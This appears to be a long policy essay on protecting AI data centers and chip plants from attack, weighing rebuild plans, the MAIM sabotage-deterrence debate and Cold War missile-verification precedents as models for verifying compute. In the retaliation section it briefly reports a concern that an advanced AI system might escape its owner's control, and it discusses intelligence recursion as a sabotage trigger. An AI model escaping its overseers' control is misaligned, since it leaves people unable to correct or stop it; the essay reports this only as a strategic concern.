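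Much of this matters more for growth than for recovery. Andreas Schierenbeck, the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, told Mint in *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom* that a data center takes one to three years to build, but its power supply can take around a decade. An attack on data centers leaves the power stations and most of the transmission lines standing, and the destroyed campuses no longer use their electricity. The owner of a ruined campus therefore has a high-capacity connection with power available, which a new developer may wait years to get. This makes rebuilding on the old site quicker, although the enemy already knows its location.

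| Item | Typical wait in 2025–26 | Need after a strike on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | About 4 months to make | Very high |
| Switchgear | About 10 months | High |
| Large transformers | 1 to 4 years | High if the attacker hit substations |
| Gas turbines | 3 to 6 years | Low where the grid survives |
| Grid connection | 2 to more than 8 years | Low on the old site |
| Building | 4 months to 2 years | High |

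Skilled workers are harder to stockpile than equipment. Utilities already report labor shortages, and the electricians who could repair a damaged campus are mostly busy building new ones. A government could reassign them to repairs, but that would delay new capacity. Crews will also refuse to work at a site that the enemy keeps attacking. Amazon's experience in Bahrain, where the second attack came during repairs, suggests that air defense has to come before reconstruction.

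### Why chip plants are a different kind of target

Destroying a data center removes compute that a country already has, while destroying a chip plant removes compute that it would have had later. The table compares the two, again with compute that starts at 1 and triples every year, and on the assumption that the attack on chip plants stops all new chips for three years.

| Years after the attack | No attack | 90% of existing compute destroyed | Chip plants destroyed | Both |
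|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 26.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

At first the attack on data centers does far more harm, but after seven months the attack on chip plants has done more, and the gap keeps growing. The growth that lets a country recover quickly from losing its data centers therefore makes losing its chip supply much worse.

Chip plants are also far more concentrated. The simulation's author thinks the world has at most ten of the most advanced chip and packaging plants, and that destroying them would eliminate more than 90 percent of new compute for years. Most belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. It makes a few dozen a year, and each costs more than $200 million. Even in peacetime, TSMC took more than three years to get its first Arizona plant from the start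 of construction to full production.

These plants can recover quickly from small shocks. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment in Taiwan working again within 10 hours. A missile that destroyed the machines would cause a much longer outage, and a fire that filled the clean rooms with soot might too.

Timing greatly limits what an attacker could gain by hitting chip plants. If a rival is six months from finishing a decisive model and already has the chips for it, stopping new production will hardly delay the model. An early attack would cause the most delay, but the attacker would then have the least evidence that the rival is close to anything dangerous.

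If China destroyed TSMC's plants, the damage would also spread far beyond its rival, because TSMC makes chips for phones, cars and data centers around the world, including for Chinese companies. China would lose the Nvidia chips that it buys or smuggles, though it could still get some chips from its own manufacturer, SMIC. Unlike a strike on a data center in Ohio, which would be an attack on the United States, a strike on TSMC's plants would harm almost every industrial economy and begin a war over Taiwan itself.

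A country that depends on foreign plants can prepare for a strike by spreading production among several countries, as TSMC has begun to do with its Arizona plants. It also has to spread packaging and memory production. When TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. A large reserve of finished chips is a poor alternative because newer models quickly surpass them.

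### A rebuild plan and what it would cost

A good reserve contains things that are cheap, slow to obtain and slow to become obsolete. Transformers meet all three conditions. An average 211-megavolt-ampere unit cost almost $3 million in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie. That price is for the type that power stations use, but it gives a reasonable guide. A campus with a gigawatt of IT power needs about seven units of that size, so a complete set of spares would cost:

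$$7 \times \$3\ \text{million} = \$21\ \text{million}$$

Spare electrical equipment would cost less than a tenth of a percent of the campus's $38 billion cost. Buying it could be worthwhile even at several times the price, because it could save years of waiting for replacements. The spares have to match the voltages on site, which is easier if companies agree on a few standard designs. They should also be stored far enough from the originals that one attack can't destroy both.

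Prepared sites are the more expensive part of the plan. A prepared site has land, permits, fiber and a working substation, but no servers. Land, buildings and utility works usually cost $12 billion per gigawatt. A prepared site might cost a quarter of that, or $3 billion, and spare switchgear, chillers and pumps might add $0.3 billion. The $3 billion and $0.3 billion figures are guesses. A utility would also have to be willing to hold a gigawatt of capacity for a customer that might never use it. A government could let factories or cryptocurrency miners use the power in the meantime if they agreed to leave at short notice.

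The other preparation is legal power to reassign private compute. The Defense Production Act lets the American president put defense orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. It is less clear whether the act would let him give one company's data center to a competitor, and the owner would certainly demand compensation. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet may be a better model. Under that program, airlines promise aircraft for military emergencies in return for government business in peacetime. The Pentagon has activated it three times, in 1990, 2003 and 2021. Cloud companies could similarly promise a fixed share of their chips. If we assume these agreements cost $0.1 billion a year per gigawatt, we can compare the plan with an idle duplicate campus over ten years, with servers replaced after five.

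| | Rebuild plan, per gigawatt | Idle duplicate, per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $3.3 billion | $38 billion |
| Further cost over ten years | $1 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $4.3 billion | $64 billion |
| Time to replace the lost campus | Perhaps 8 months | Minutes to days |

The table leaves out electricity and the cost of replacing the destroyed campus, which the owner would eventually pay in either case. The duplicate costs about $60 billion more and saves about eight months. A gigawatt of recent chips earns roughly $2 billion a month, so eight months are worth about $16 billion. Even if an attack were certain, a government would have to value the compute at nearly four times its commercial revenue to justify an idle duplicate. It might value a small military reserve that highly, but is unlikely to value a whole campus that way.

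Reassigned compute can fill part of the eight-month gap if the transfer works. A model that runs on Nvidia chips may need weeks of engineering before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's, and companies rarely give a competitor's staff access to their systems. The companies are unlikely to solve either problem smoothly the first time, so the agreements should require them to practice the transfer every year with a real model.

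## Preemption, prevention and crisis stability

A rival has less reason to destroy a campus if its owner can replace it in eight months. But the rival may also wonder why the owner is preparing for an attack. Whether protection makes an attack less likely therefore depends on what the rival fears.

Strategists distinguish between preemption, which means striking first because the other side seems about to attack, and prevention, which means striking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A crisis is stable if neither side would gain by striking first.

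### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the motive for preemption in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined an armed homeowner who surprises an armed burglar at night. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may fire because he expects the other to fire, or because he suspects that the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

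Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm if its enemy struck first, 40 if it struck first and absorbed a weakened reply, and none if nobody attacked. It does better by striking if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is higher than:

$$\frac{40}{100} = 40\%$$

The enemy makes the same calculation, so each side's fear increases the other's. Survivable missiles weaken this effect. If retaliation for a first strike would still cause 95 units of harm, a government would have to be 95 percent sure of an attack before striking first made sense.

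### Why compute fits prevention better

Destroying a rival's data centers would leave his missiles intact, so striking first does little to reduce one's own losses.

Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a spiral of preemption. Each side expects the other to attack if it suspects that superintelligence is near, so each wants to attack first. Attacking first makes sense only if it leaves the victim unable to hit back. That could happen if a few data center campuses ran most of a country's cyberattacks or air defenses, because destroying them would partly disarm it.

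Prevention is a stronger motive for attack than preemption. A state that expects a rival to overtake it for good may prefer to fight while it still can. The rival could promise not to abuse its future strength, but Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that the United States could bind itself to such a promise before gaining a decisive advantage. He suggests designing American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor system that lacks this safeguard, but he thinks the United States might not accept such a restriction.

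Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon to use. Israel bombed the reactor before it began operating, partly because an attack on a running reactor could have spread radioactive material. The construction schedule therefore helped determine the date of the attack. Iraq then expanded its secret nuclear work, so the raid may have made it more determined to get a bomb.

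MAIM's threat to sabotage bids for AI dominance follows the same logic. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this threat to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They call both "preemption," but "prevention" is more accurate.

### A simple rule for when a state strikes

A state has reason to strike when:

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times H > C$$

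Here $p_0$ is the chance of the outcome it fears if it holds back, $p_1$ is the chance if it strikes, $H$ is the harm that outcome would do, and $C$ is the expected harm from retaliation. The feared outcome might be that a rival alone controls superintelligence, or that the rival builds it and loses control of it.

Set $H$ at 100, so that each percentage point is worth 1. Suppose the attacker thinks the feared outcome has a 30 percent chance of happening, a strike has an 80 percent chance of success, and success would halve the danger. The strike then reduces the danger by:

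$$30 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 12\ \text{points}$$

If the expected cost of retaliation is 5, the state strikes.

All of these numbers are the attacker's beliefs, which may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND argues that even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, fear that a rival is close to building such an AI could lead to war.

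James Fearon, another contributor, thinks AGI will probably leave nuclear deterrence intact. Nobody could fully test a disarming attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and deliver its weapons in other ways. A leader who accepted this would fear a rival's superintelligence less. If that lowered $H$ from 100 to 40, the same strike would be worth only 4.8, slightly too little to justify it.

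Mueller describes three ways to avert a preventive strike, and each changes a different part of the rule. Denial makes the strike achieve less, punishment raises $C$, and reassurance lowers $p_0$. The strategies for protecting compute are mostly forms of denial. The table uses invented numbers and an initial danger of 30 percent to show how each could change the attacker's decision.

| Protection | Chance that the strike succeeds | Danger removed by a success | Fall in danger (points) | Cost of retaliation | Strike? |
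|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Half | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| Hardening | 20% | Half | 3 | 5 | No |
| Dispersal | 40% | Half | 6 | 10 | No |
| Mobility | 20% | Half | 3 | 5 | No |
| Rebuild capacity | 80% | One sixth | 4 | 5 | No |

Dispersal increases the retaliation an attacker can expect, because the attacker has to hit many places and the victim is more likely to treat a large attack as the start of a war. Mobility is realistic only for small amounts of compute. The capacity to rebuild shortens the delay a strike causes, but doesn't stop the strike from succeeding.

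Physical protection won't stop every attack that the rule allows. A secret cyberattack that lowers the danger by 2 points is worthwhile if the attacker's expected loss is 1 point. A country that protects its campuses against missiles may therefore face more hacking, which is harmful but less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

### How construction can provoke a strike

The table describes finished protection. While the owner is still building that protection, the rival can see its chance to strike disappearing and may take the project as evidence of the owner's intentions.

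Suppose a rival first puts the danger at 10 percent. A strike would remove 4 points, but he judges its drawbacks equivalent to 5, so he holds back. He then sees the owner digging an enormous underground campus, concludes that this is a bid for dominance, and raises his estimate to 20 percent. A strike would now remove 8 points, so he attacks. If the owner had finished the campus, a strike would have removed only 2 points. The owner is in danger only from when the rival notices the project until it is complete.

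Construction can provoke an attack even if the rival learns nothing from it about the owner's intentions. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the project is dangerous but expects better intelligence within a year. There is a one in four chance that the new intelligence will raise this estimate to 60 percent. Otherwise, it will show that the project is harmless. The table gives the value of each choice after subtracting the harm from retaliation.

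| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Strike today | 15 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 5 | 1 |
| Wait, if the campus stays vulnerable | ¼ × (60 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 5) | 4.75 |
| Wait, if the bunker will be finished | ¼ × (60 × 0.2 × 0.5 − 5) | 0.25 |

If the campus stays vulnerable, the rival does best to wait and strike only if later evidence indicates that the project is dangerous. If the bunker will be ready before that evidence arrives, he does better to strike today, even though there is a three in four chance that the project is harmless. This is the best argument for leaving data centers vulnerable, since a rival who can still act later has less reason to act on weak evidence now.

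The strategies differ in how long an attacker has to strike before the protection takes effect. Burying a large campus takes years of visible work, and the campus is not protected until that work is done. Dispersal takes effect site by site, so the attacker faces no single deadline. A government can also buy containers gradually, but sending them out during a crisis would carry the same risk of a false alarm as sending out the MX trains.

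Spare electrical transformers are the least provocative preparation for rebuilding, because they fit in a warehouse and don't speed up AI development before an attack. A prepared site with a gigawatt of power is more ambiguous, because its owner could expand by filling it with chips.

### What MAIM asks states to do

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states will want to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and try to make that threat orderly. They argue that the bid endangers every other state whether or not the rival keeps control of what it builds. If every state expects sabotage, that should deter each of them from trying to get far ahead alone.

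The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation develops the next. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

A state that detects such a project would climb an escalation ladder, beginning with spying and covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether those measures are enough.

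Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to discuss which projects they would consider intolerable, and to accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, but they think a more stable version would need one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Delaney adds that anyone who favors MAIM should also want the sites to be separate from critical infrastructure. Under the strike rule, remote siting makes an attack more likely because the victim will probably retaliate less if fewer people die. If the attacker's expected losses fell from 5 to 3, a strike worth 4 would become attractive. A government that thinks sabotage may be necessary to stop a disaster could accept the higher risk of attack. One that mainly wants to avoid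 attacks on its own territory would probably reject remote siting.

### The ABM Treaty as a model

The advice against fortifying data centers follows the example of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses to two sites each, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each, with at most 100 interceptors. A country with a strong nationwide defense might have hoped to strike first and shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived. The other side would have responded by building more missiles. The limits left both countries open to retaliation, which made a first strike less attractive.

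Hendrycks and colleagues want something similar for AI. If data centers stay vulnerable, no state can expect to finish a bid for dominance, so none has a good reason to start one.

MAIM resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty less than it first appears to. The treaty left cities exposed but let the United States and the Soviet Union protect their nuclear weapons in silos and submarines, and each could use its one permitted defense site to guard a missile field. MAIM would instead leave the capability that a rival fears exposed, and so easier to attack.

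Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM would make first strikes an accepted practice. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they used the nuclear parallel mainly to teach and that their case rests on features particular to AI. They want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with better verification. That is a fair defense of MAIM, but it also makes the success of the ABM Treaty weak evidence for leaving data centers exposed.

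The treaty also bound both sides, and each could check the other's compliance by satellite until the United States withdrew in 2002. Without an agreement, a government that left its own campuses exposed would have no assurance that its rival was doing the same. Its campuses would also be exposed to every other country, and the only countries that have openly bombed data centers so far did so for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

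An agreement could avoid part of this problem by permitting protection against drones while restricting deep burial. A campus could then have screens, concrete around its transformers and some air defense, but a major power could still destroy it with heavy missiles. The ABM Treaty was a similar compromise that limited missile defenses without banning them.

### The case for survivable compute

Mazarr wants to remove the temptation to strike rather than manage it. He recommends hiding, dispersing, hardening and actively defending parts of the AI system, and adding spare capacity, so that no one could expect a first strike to work. He also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.

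Protecting compute is one part of his plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He also wants better intelligence on Chinese AI, continued investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, and society-wide preparation for AI-related disasters. In terms of the strike rule, protecting compute reduces what an attack would achieve, promises and intelligence lower the attacker's estimate of the danger, and keeping up in AI limits the harm a rival's progress could do.

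In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid a disaster however the technology develops and to leave leaders with more choices afterward. They don't expect the strategy to win the AI race or slow it down.

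Mazarr's case depends partly on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and often with years passing before a discovery becomes a product or a weapon. If so, neither side will face a moment when it must strike or lose everything. He acknowledges that leaders may believe otherwise, and that a single obvious threshold would change the situation.

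Hendrycks and Khoja expect much faster change, because automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. They think a heavily fortified race would cause panic. If they are right about the speed, protection alone will not reassure a rival, because it blocks the attack that was the rival's only way to avoid defeat.

Mazarr's approach also works much better between countries that can keep up with each other. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might choose outright war if it gave up hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Fortifying American data centers would not help Russia keep up, though Russia would still have to weigh the consequences of fighting a nuclear power.

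### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the best-known objections to MAIM in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI depends on poorly secured companies, a fragile chip supply, and multibillion-dollar data centers whose size and heat make them hard to put underground.

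An attacker probably wouldn't need to hit hundreds of targets to slow one company's largest project, since a single campus may hold most of that company's compute. But even attacks on several dozen sites might delay a whole country's AI development by only a few years.

Rehman and colleagues also argued that a credible threat might not deter anyone, because a state would lose its AI program whether it gave in or was attacked, and so might as well continue. This overstates the case when the attack is physical. A state that stops early can keep its chips and use them for something else, while one that loses a gigawatt campus loses about $38 billion of property. The argument is much stronger for mild sabotage, which may set the victim back only a few weeks.

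Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and early sabotage would show how seriously its rivals took the matter. They also think a state that hardens its projects and rejects talks would confirm its hostile intentions. This makes the construction problem worse, because a government that builds a bunker out of fear would look the same as one that builds it to win.

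In MIRI's essay, Abecassis argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it, because developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects. Both slowed down but kept going, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

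A state that stands to gain world domination is unlikely to give up because of a delay, so Abecassis thinks MAIM would need threats of wider punishment, which are more likely to lead to war. His argument implies that survivable compute could be dangerous, because if protection makes limited sabotage useless, an attacker that still thinks it must act may go straight to something more destructive.

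RAND also objects that the threatened side has a reason to hurry, and perhaps to skip safety tests, because it may be able to block the attack if it reaches superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Even if so, the threatened side would still have an incentive to hurry. Survivable compute reduces that incentive, because an owner who expects his project to outlast an attack can be more careful.

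### Retaliation against the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough weapons survive to make devastating retaliation almost certain. They thought AI lacked most of these features. They also noted that a nuclear weapon can't launch itself, while an advanced AI system might escape its owner's control.

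Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. Sabotage disrupts a dangerous project whether or not the victim learns who did it. The reply is largely right, but attribution still matters because a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous will be bolder.

The IAPS authors' stronger point is that the victim may deter the sabotage. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review as a sign that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If a leader thinks nuclear war would be ten times as bad as the outcome he fears, it would cause 1,000 units of harm. Even a 1 percent chance of it then adds:

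$$0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$$

That alone prevents almost every strike in the earlier examples. China might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation, harden its AI development and hide its progress. They admit this is risky. Under the rule, the threat of retaliation and the hardening discourage a strike, but secrecy could raise the rival's estimate of the danger enough to cancel this effect.

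### Would anyone know when to strike?

MAIM requires each side to watch the other's progress, and AI Frontiers' essay doubts that either can do it well. Counting chips and data centers misses improvements in algorithms. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing than competing models. Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow, and they have many companies to watch, including at least a dozen American labs developing leading models. Spying can also raise tensions, because a spy watching a project can steal from it.

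Suppose that one in ten large projects is really dangerous. A good intelligence service raises the alarm about 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 31\%$$

A state that struck after every alarm would be wrong in about two of every three strikes and would still miss a fifth of the dangerous projects. Hiding and dispersing compute would probably make both errors more common. Rehman and colleagues feared that such uncertainty would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

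Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous but say it would be just as dangerous without MAIM. They argue that states that feared each other's AI would spy and attack anyway, and that MAIM would add talks, warnings and inspections. The argument is persuasive about talks and inspections, but states could adopt those without threatening sabotage, and a standing threat gives companies and governments more reason to hide their work.

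Another difficulty is that AI improves gradually, so a state can approach any limit in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can deter without precise limits. They point out that American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But training a slightly better model is routine and, unlike taking down the grid, not an obvious act of aggression.

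Abecassis recommends a much earlier limit, on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Such a limit would be easier to monitor, though it would delay some of the benefits of AI. He also considers MAIM's argument circular because a state is supposed to threaten sabotage to demand inspections, but may need the inspections to know whether the threat is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could begin with vague limits and espionage, then agree on clearer and earlier limits as inspections improve.

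### How likely is MAIM?

Delaney breaks the argument into three steps. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together these make:

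$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%$$

These numbers are one researcher's judgments, but they help show where people disagree. Fearon's argument mostly concerns the first number, and doubts about whether an attack could hit enough targets concern the second. Hardening could lower the second and third, because an attack would achieve less and the United States would have less reason to give in.

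Delaney points out that advice on protection depends on which future one prefers. Someone who wants MAIM to slow AI development should oppose hardening and even the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and sabotage projects without bombing them. Someone who wants the United States to race should support hardening, distributed training and threats of severe retaliation. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding nuclear war could reasonably choose neither approach.

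No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM or the promise of restraint that Mazarr recommends. He writes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. He also writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a long contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If that is accurate, neither government currently sees much to gain from a preventive strike.

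### When survivability calms a crisis

Finishing protection before a crisis removes a target, but starting it during one gives the attacker a reason to strike before the work is done. Protection matters even more once a war has started. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less extreme if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. A strike would then bring little additional retaliation, so even a modest military gain could justify it.

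The purpose of the protected compute matters too. A rival has little reason to fear extra copies of existing weights, or a small inference reserve that keeps military software running. A bunker large enough to train the next generation of models is much more threatening, because its owner could continue the project that alarmed the rival. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage anyone who tried to build a large underground data center.

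Survivability is most stabilizing when both sides have it and each believes it can keep up with the other, and most dangerous when only the leader has it and the other side expects to fall permanently behind. The leader can reduce that danger by explaining the purpose of a large protected site before construction starts and giving the rival some way to verify it. Without verification, the rival would have to trust the leader's account of how it was using the chips inside.

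## Verifying dispersed or mobile compute: the missile treaties as precedent

A government that promises to limit its protected compute could prove it is keeping the promise by telling its rival where all the chips are, but the rival would then know where to aim. MAIM faces the same conflict because it relies on rivals seeing each other's projects. American and Soviet negotiators dealt with this problem when both countries planned mobile missiles. They agreed to let each side check how many missiles the other had without always knowing where they were.

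### Shelters that satellites could look into

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, though the US Senate never ratified it. It capped each side's missile launchers but provided for no inspectors, so each side had to rely on its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. This made the US plan to hide MX missiles among desert shelters hard to verify, because satellite images could show how many shelters there were but not how many held missiles.

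GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a plan to let the Soviets count MX missiles without learning which shelters to attack. The Air Force would assemble every missile in one area, in view of Soviet satellites, and take each one along a specially strengthened road to its own cluster of 23 shelters. Barriers would then close off the cluster, and removing a barrier would leave marks visible from space. The Soviets could therefore count the missiles going in and know that each cluster still held only one.

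As a further check, crews would have uncovered two view ports in every shelter roof at least once a year, digging away five feet of earth each time. The Air Force would then have had to shuffle the missiles to hide them again. The barriers, view ports and other extra features would have cost about $1 billion. GAO thought the view ports were unnecessary, because controlled assembly should already have prevented anyone from secretly adding missiles. The Pentagon also hoped to set a precedent for any mobile missiles the Soviets might build.

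Disputes were hard to settle with satellites alone. In a December 1985 report, President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II and several other agreements (quoted in Schneider, 2026, *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*). The United States complained that the Soviets encrypted the signals from missile tests. A later treaty, START I, required both sides to broadcast test data openly, except on up to 11 flights a year.

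### Inspectors at the gates of Votkinsk

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In principle, a total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because any banned missile is a violation. But the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a similar first stage and canister. The American side in particular insisted on monitoring the plant, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections* (National Academies Press).

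The INF Treaty gave each side the right to monitor one plant's exits continuously for 13 years (Reagan Library, 1987). The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the inspections at Votkinsk, where up to 30 Americans lived and checked railcars large enough to hold a banned missile. They could never enter the plant. They told the SS-20 and SS-25 apart by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. An X-ray machine called CargoScan was supposed to show this length through the side of the railcar. The inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket motor plant in Utah.

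Shortly before the treaty took effect, the two sides argued over 66 centimeters of canister length, which affected what inspectors could open. Negotiators had to amend the agreement by telephone after they had initialed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Announcement From Shultz Was Premature*.

A more serious dispute began on March 1, 1990, when a missile left Votkinsk and the Soviets refused to let the Americans X-ray it. They had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready. The railcar sat in the American compound for more than a week before the Soviets took it away, and two more then left without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described his protest as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then. The two governments sent experts to the plant, and CargoScan was working by the end of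 the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

By then, almost 21 months had passed since the first inspectors arrived. A compute treaty should therefore settle how its equipment will work before depending on it, and it also needs a simple fallback. At Votkinsk, the Americans could still measure the railcars, and during the dispute they had a canister opened to see what was inside.

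The INF Treaty also let each side visit declared missile sites 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. When a missile was moved, its owner had to report the journey within 48 hours after it ended and give the missile's location for at least one point in every four days of travel. For a few years, the treaty even covered SS-25s, which it permitted. Within six hours of an American request, the Soviets had to open the garage roofs at a chosen base and bring the missiles outside. They did this six times in the first year while American satellites took photographs, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

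The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in August 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The treaty's collapse is weak evidence against inspections, since they had stopped years earlier. However, inspectors at the gates of the Votkinsk plant would probably have missed a missile made elsewhere.

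### How START I counted missiles that could hide

START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles instead of banning them, so inspectors had to count mobile launchers that were allowed to move. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* assigned each group of road-mobile launchers to a restricted area of at most 5 square kilometers. Each area could hold at most ten launchers, with no garage space for extra ones. The launchers could move within a surrounding deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, about the size of Mississippi.

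By the blast figures for the Midgetman truck, one 550-kiloton warhead could destroy even the tougher type of truck throughout a circular restricted area of that size. To cover a whole deployment area against the weaker type, an attacker would need about:

$$\frac{125{,}000}{79} \approx 1{,}600\ \text{warheads}$$

Attacking the whole area where the mobile launchers could disperse would take a third of the 4,900 warheads that START allowed each side on its ballistic missiles. An attacker could use fewer by aiming only along roads, but the launchers were still far safer once they had left their bases. The treaty therefore made launchers easy to count in peacetime, when they were also easy to hit, and let them disperse and hide in a crisis.

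Every mobile missile had its own identifier, which inspectors could check. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty*, each side updated its full data every six months. It also gave 24 hours' notice before moving a deployed mobile launcher to another base, and confirmed its arrival within 48 hours. Each side reported the transit of spare missiles only afterward.

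Each side could ask to see launchers in the open seven times a year. A request could cover up to a tenth of the other side's road-mobile launchers, all at one base. The owner had 12 hours to bring them out and could put them away 18 hours after the request. The treaty also provided for inspections of bases and warheads, and continuous monitoring of plants that made mobile missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists television cameras among the equipment for the plant gates.

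Submarines had even more freedom to hide. START counted a submarine's missile launchers from the day the vessel first entered the water, wherever it later sailed. The treaty also banned underground facilities for missile submarines, where satellites could not have counted them.

### Applying the rules to chips

Most of these rules have a rough equivalent for compute.

| Missile rule | Equivalent for compute | Main weakness |
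|---|---|---|
| Declared bases | A list of every site above an agreed size | Small sites resemble ordinary data centers |
| An identifier on each mobile missile | A registry of AI chips by serial number | Millions of chips are already in use |
| Monitoring at missile plants | Counting chips at fabrication and packaging plants | Most leading plants are in Taiwan |
| Notice of movements | Notice of sales and transfers between sites | Owners could leave things out |
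| Open display on request | Showing racks or containers that the inspector chooses | Reveals the hardware but not its use |
| No concealment from satellites | No camouflage over power and cooling equipment | Conflicts with protection against drones |

Counting chips at the factory is probably the most useful measure, because so few plants make and package the most advanced chips. Every chip that left the factory would later have to appear at a declared site or in a record of destroyed chips. The INF Treaty was strict about destruction, requiring crews to cut launchers in two away from any assembly joint so that nobody could bolt the halves back together.

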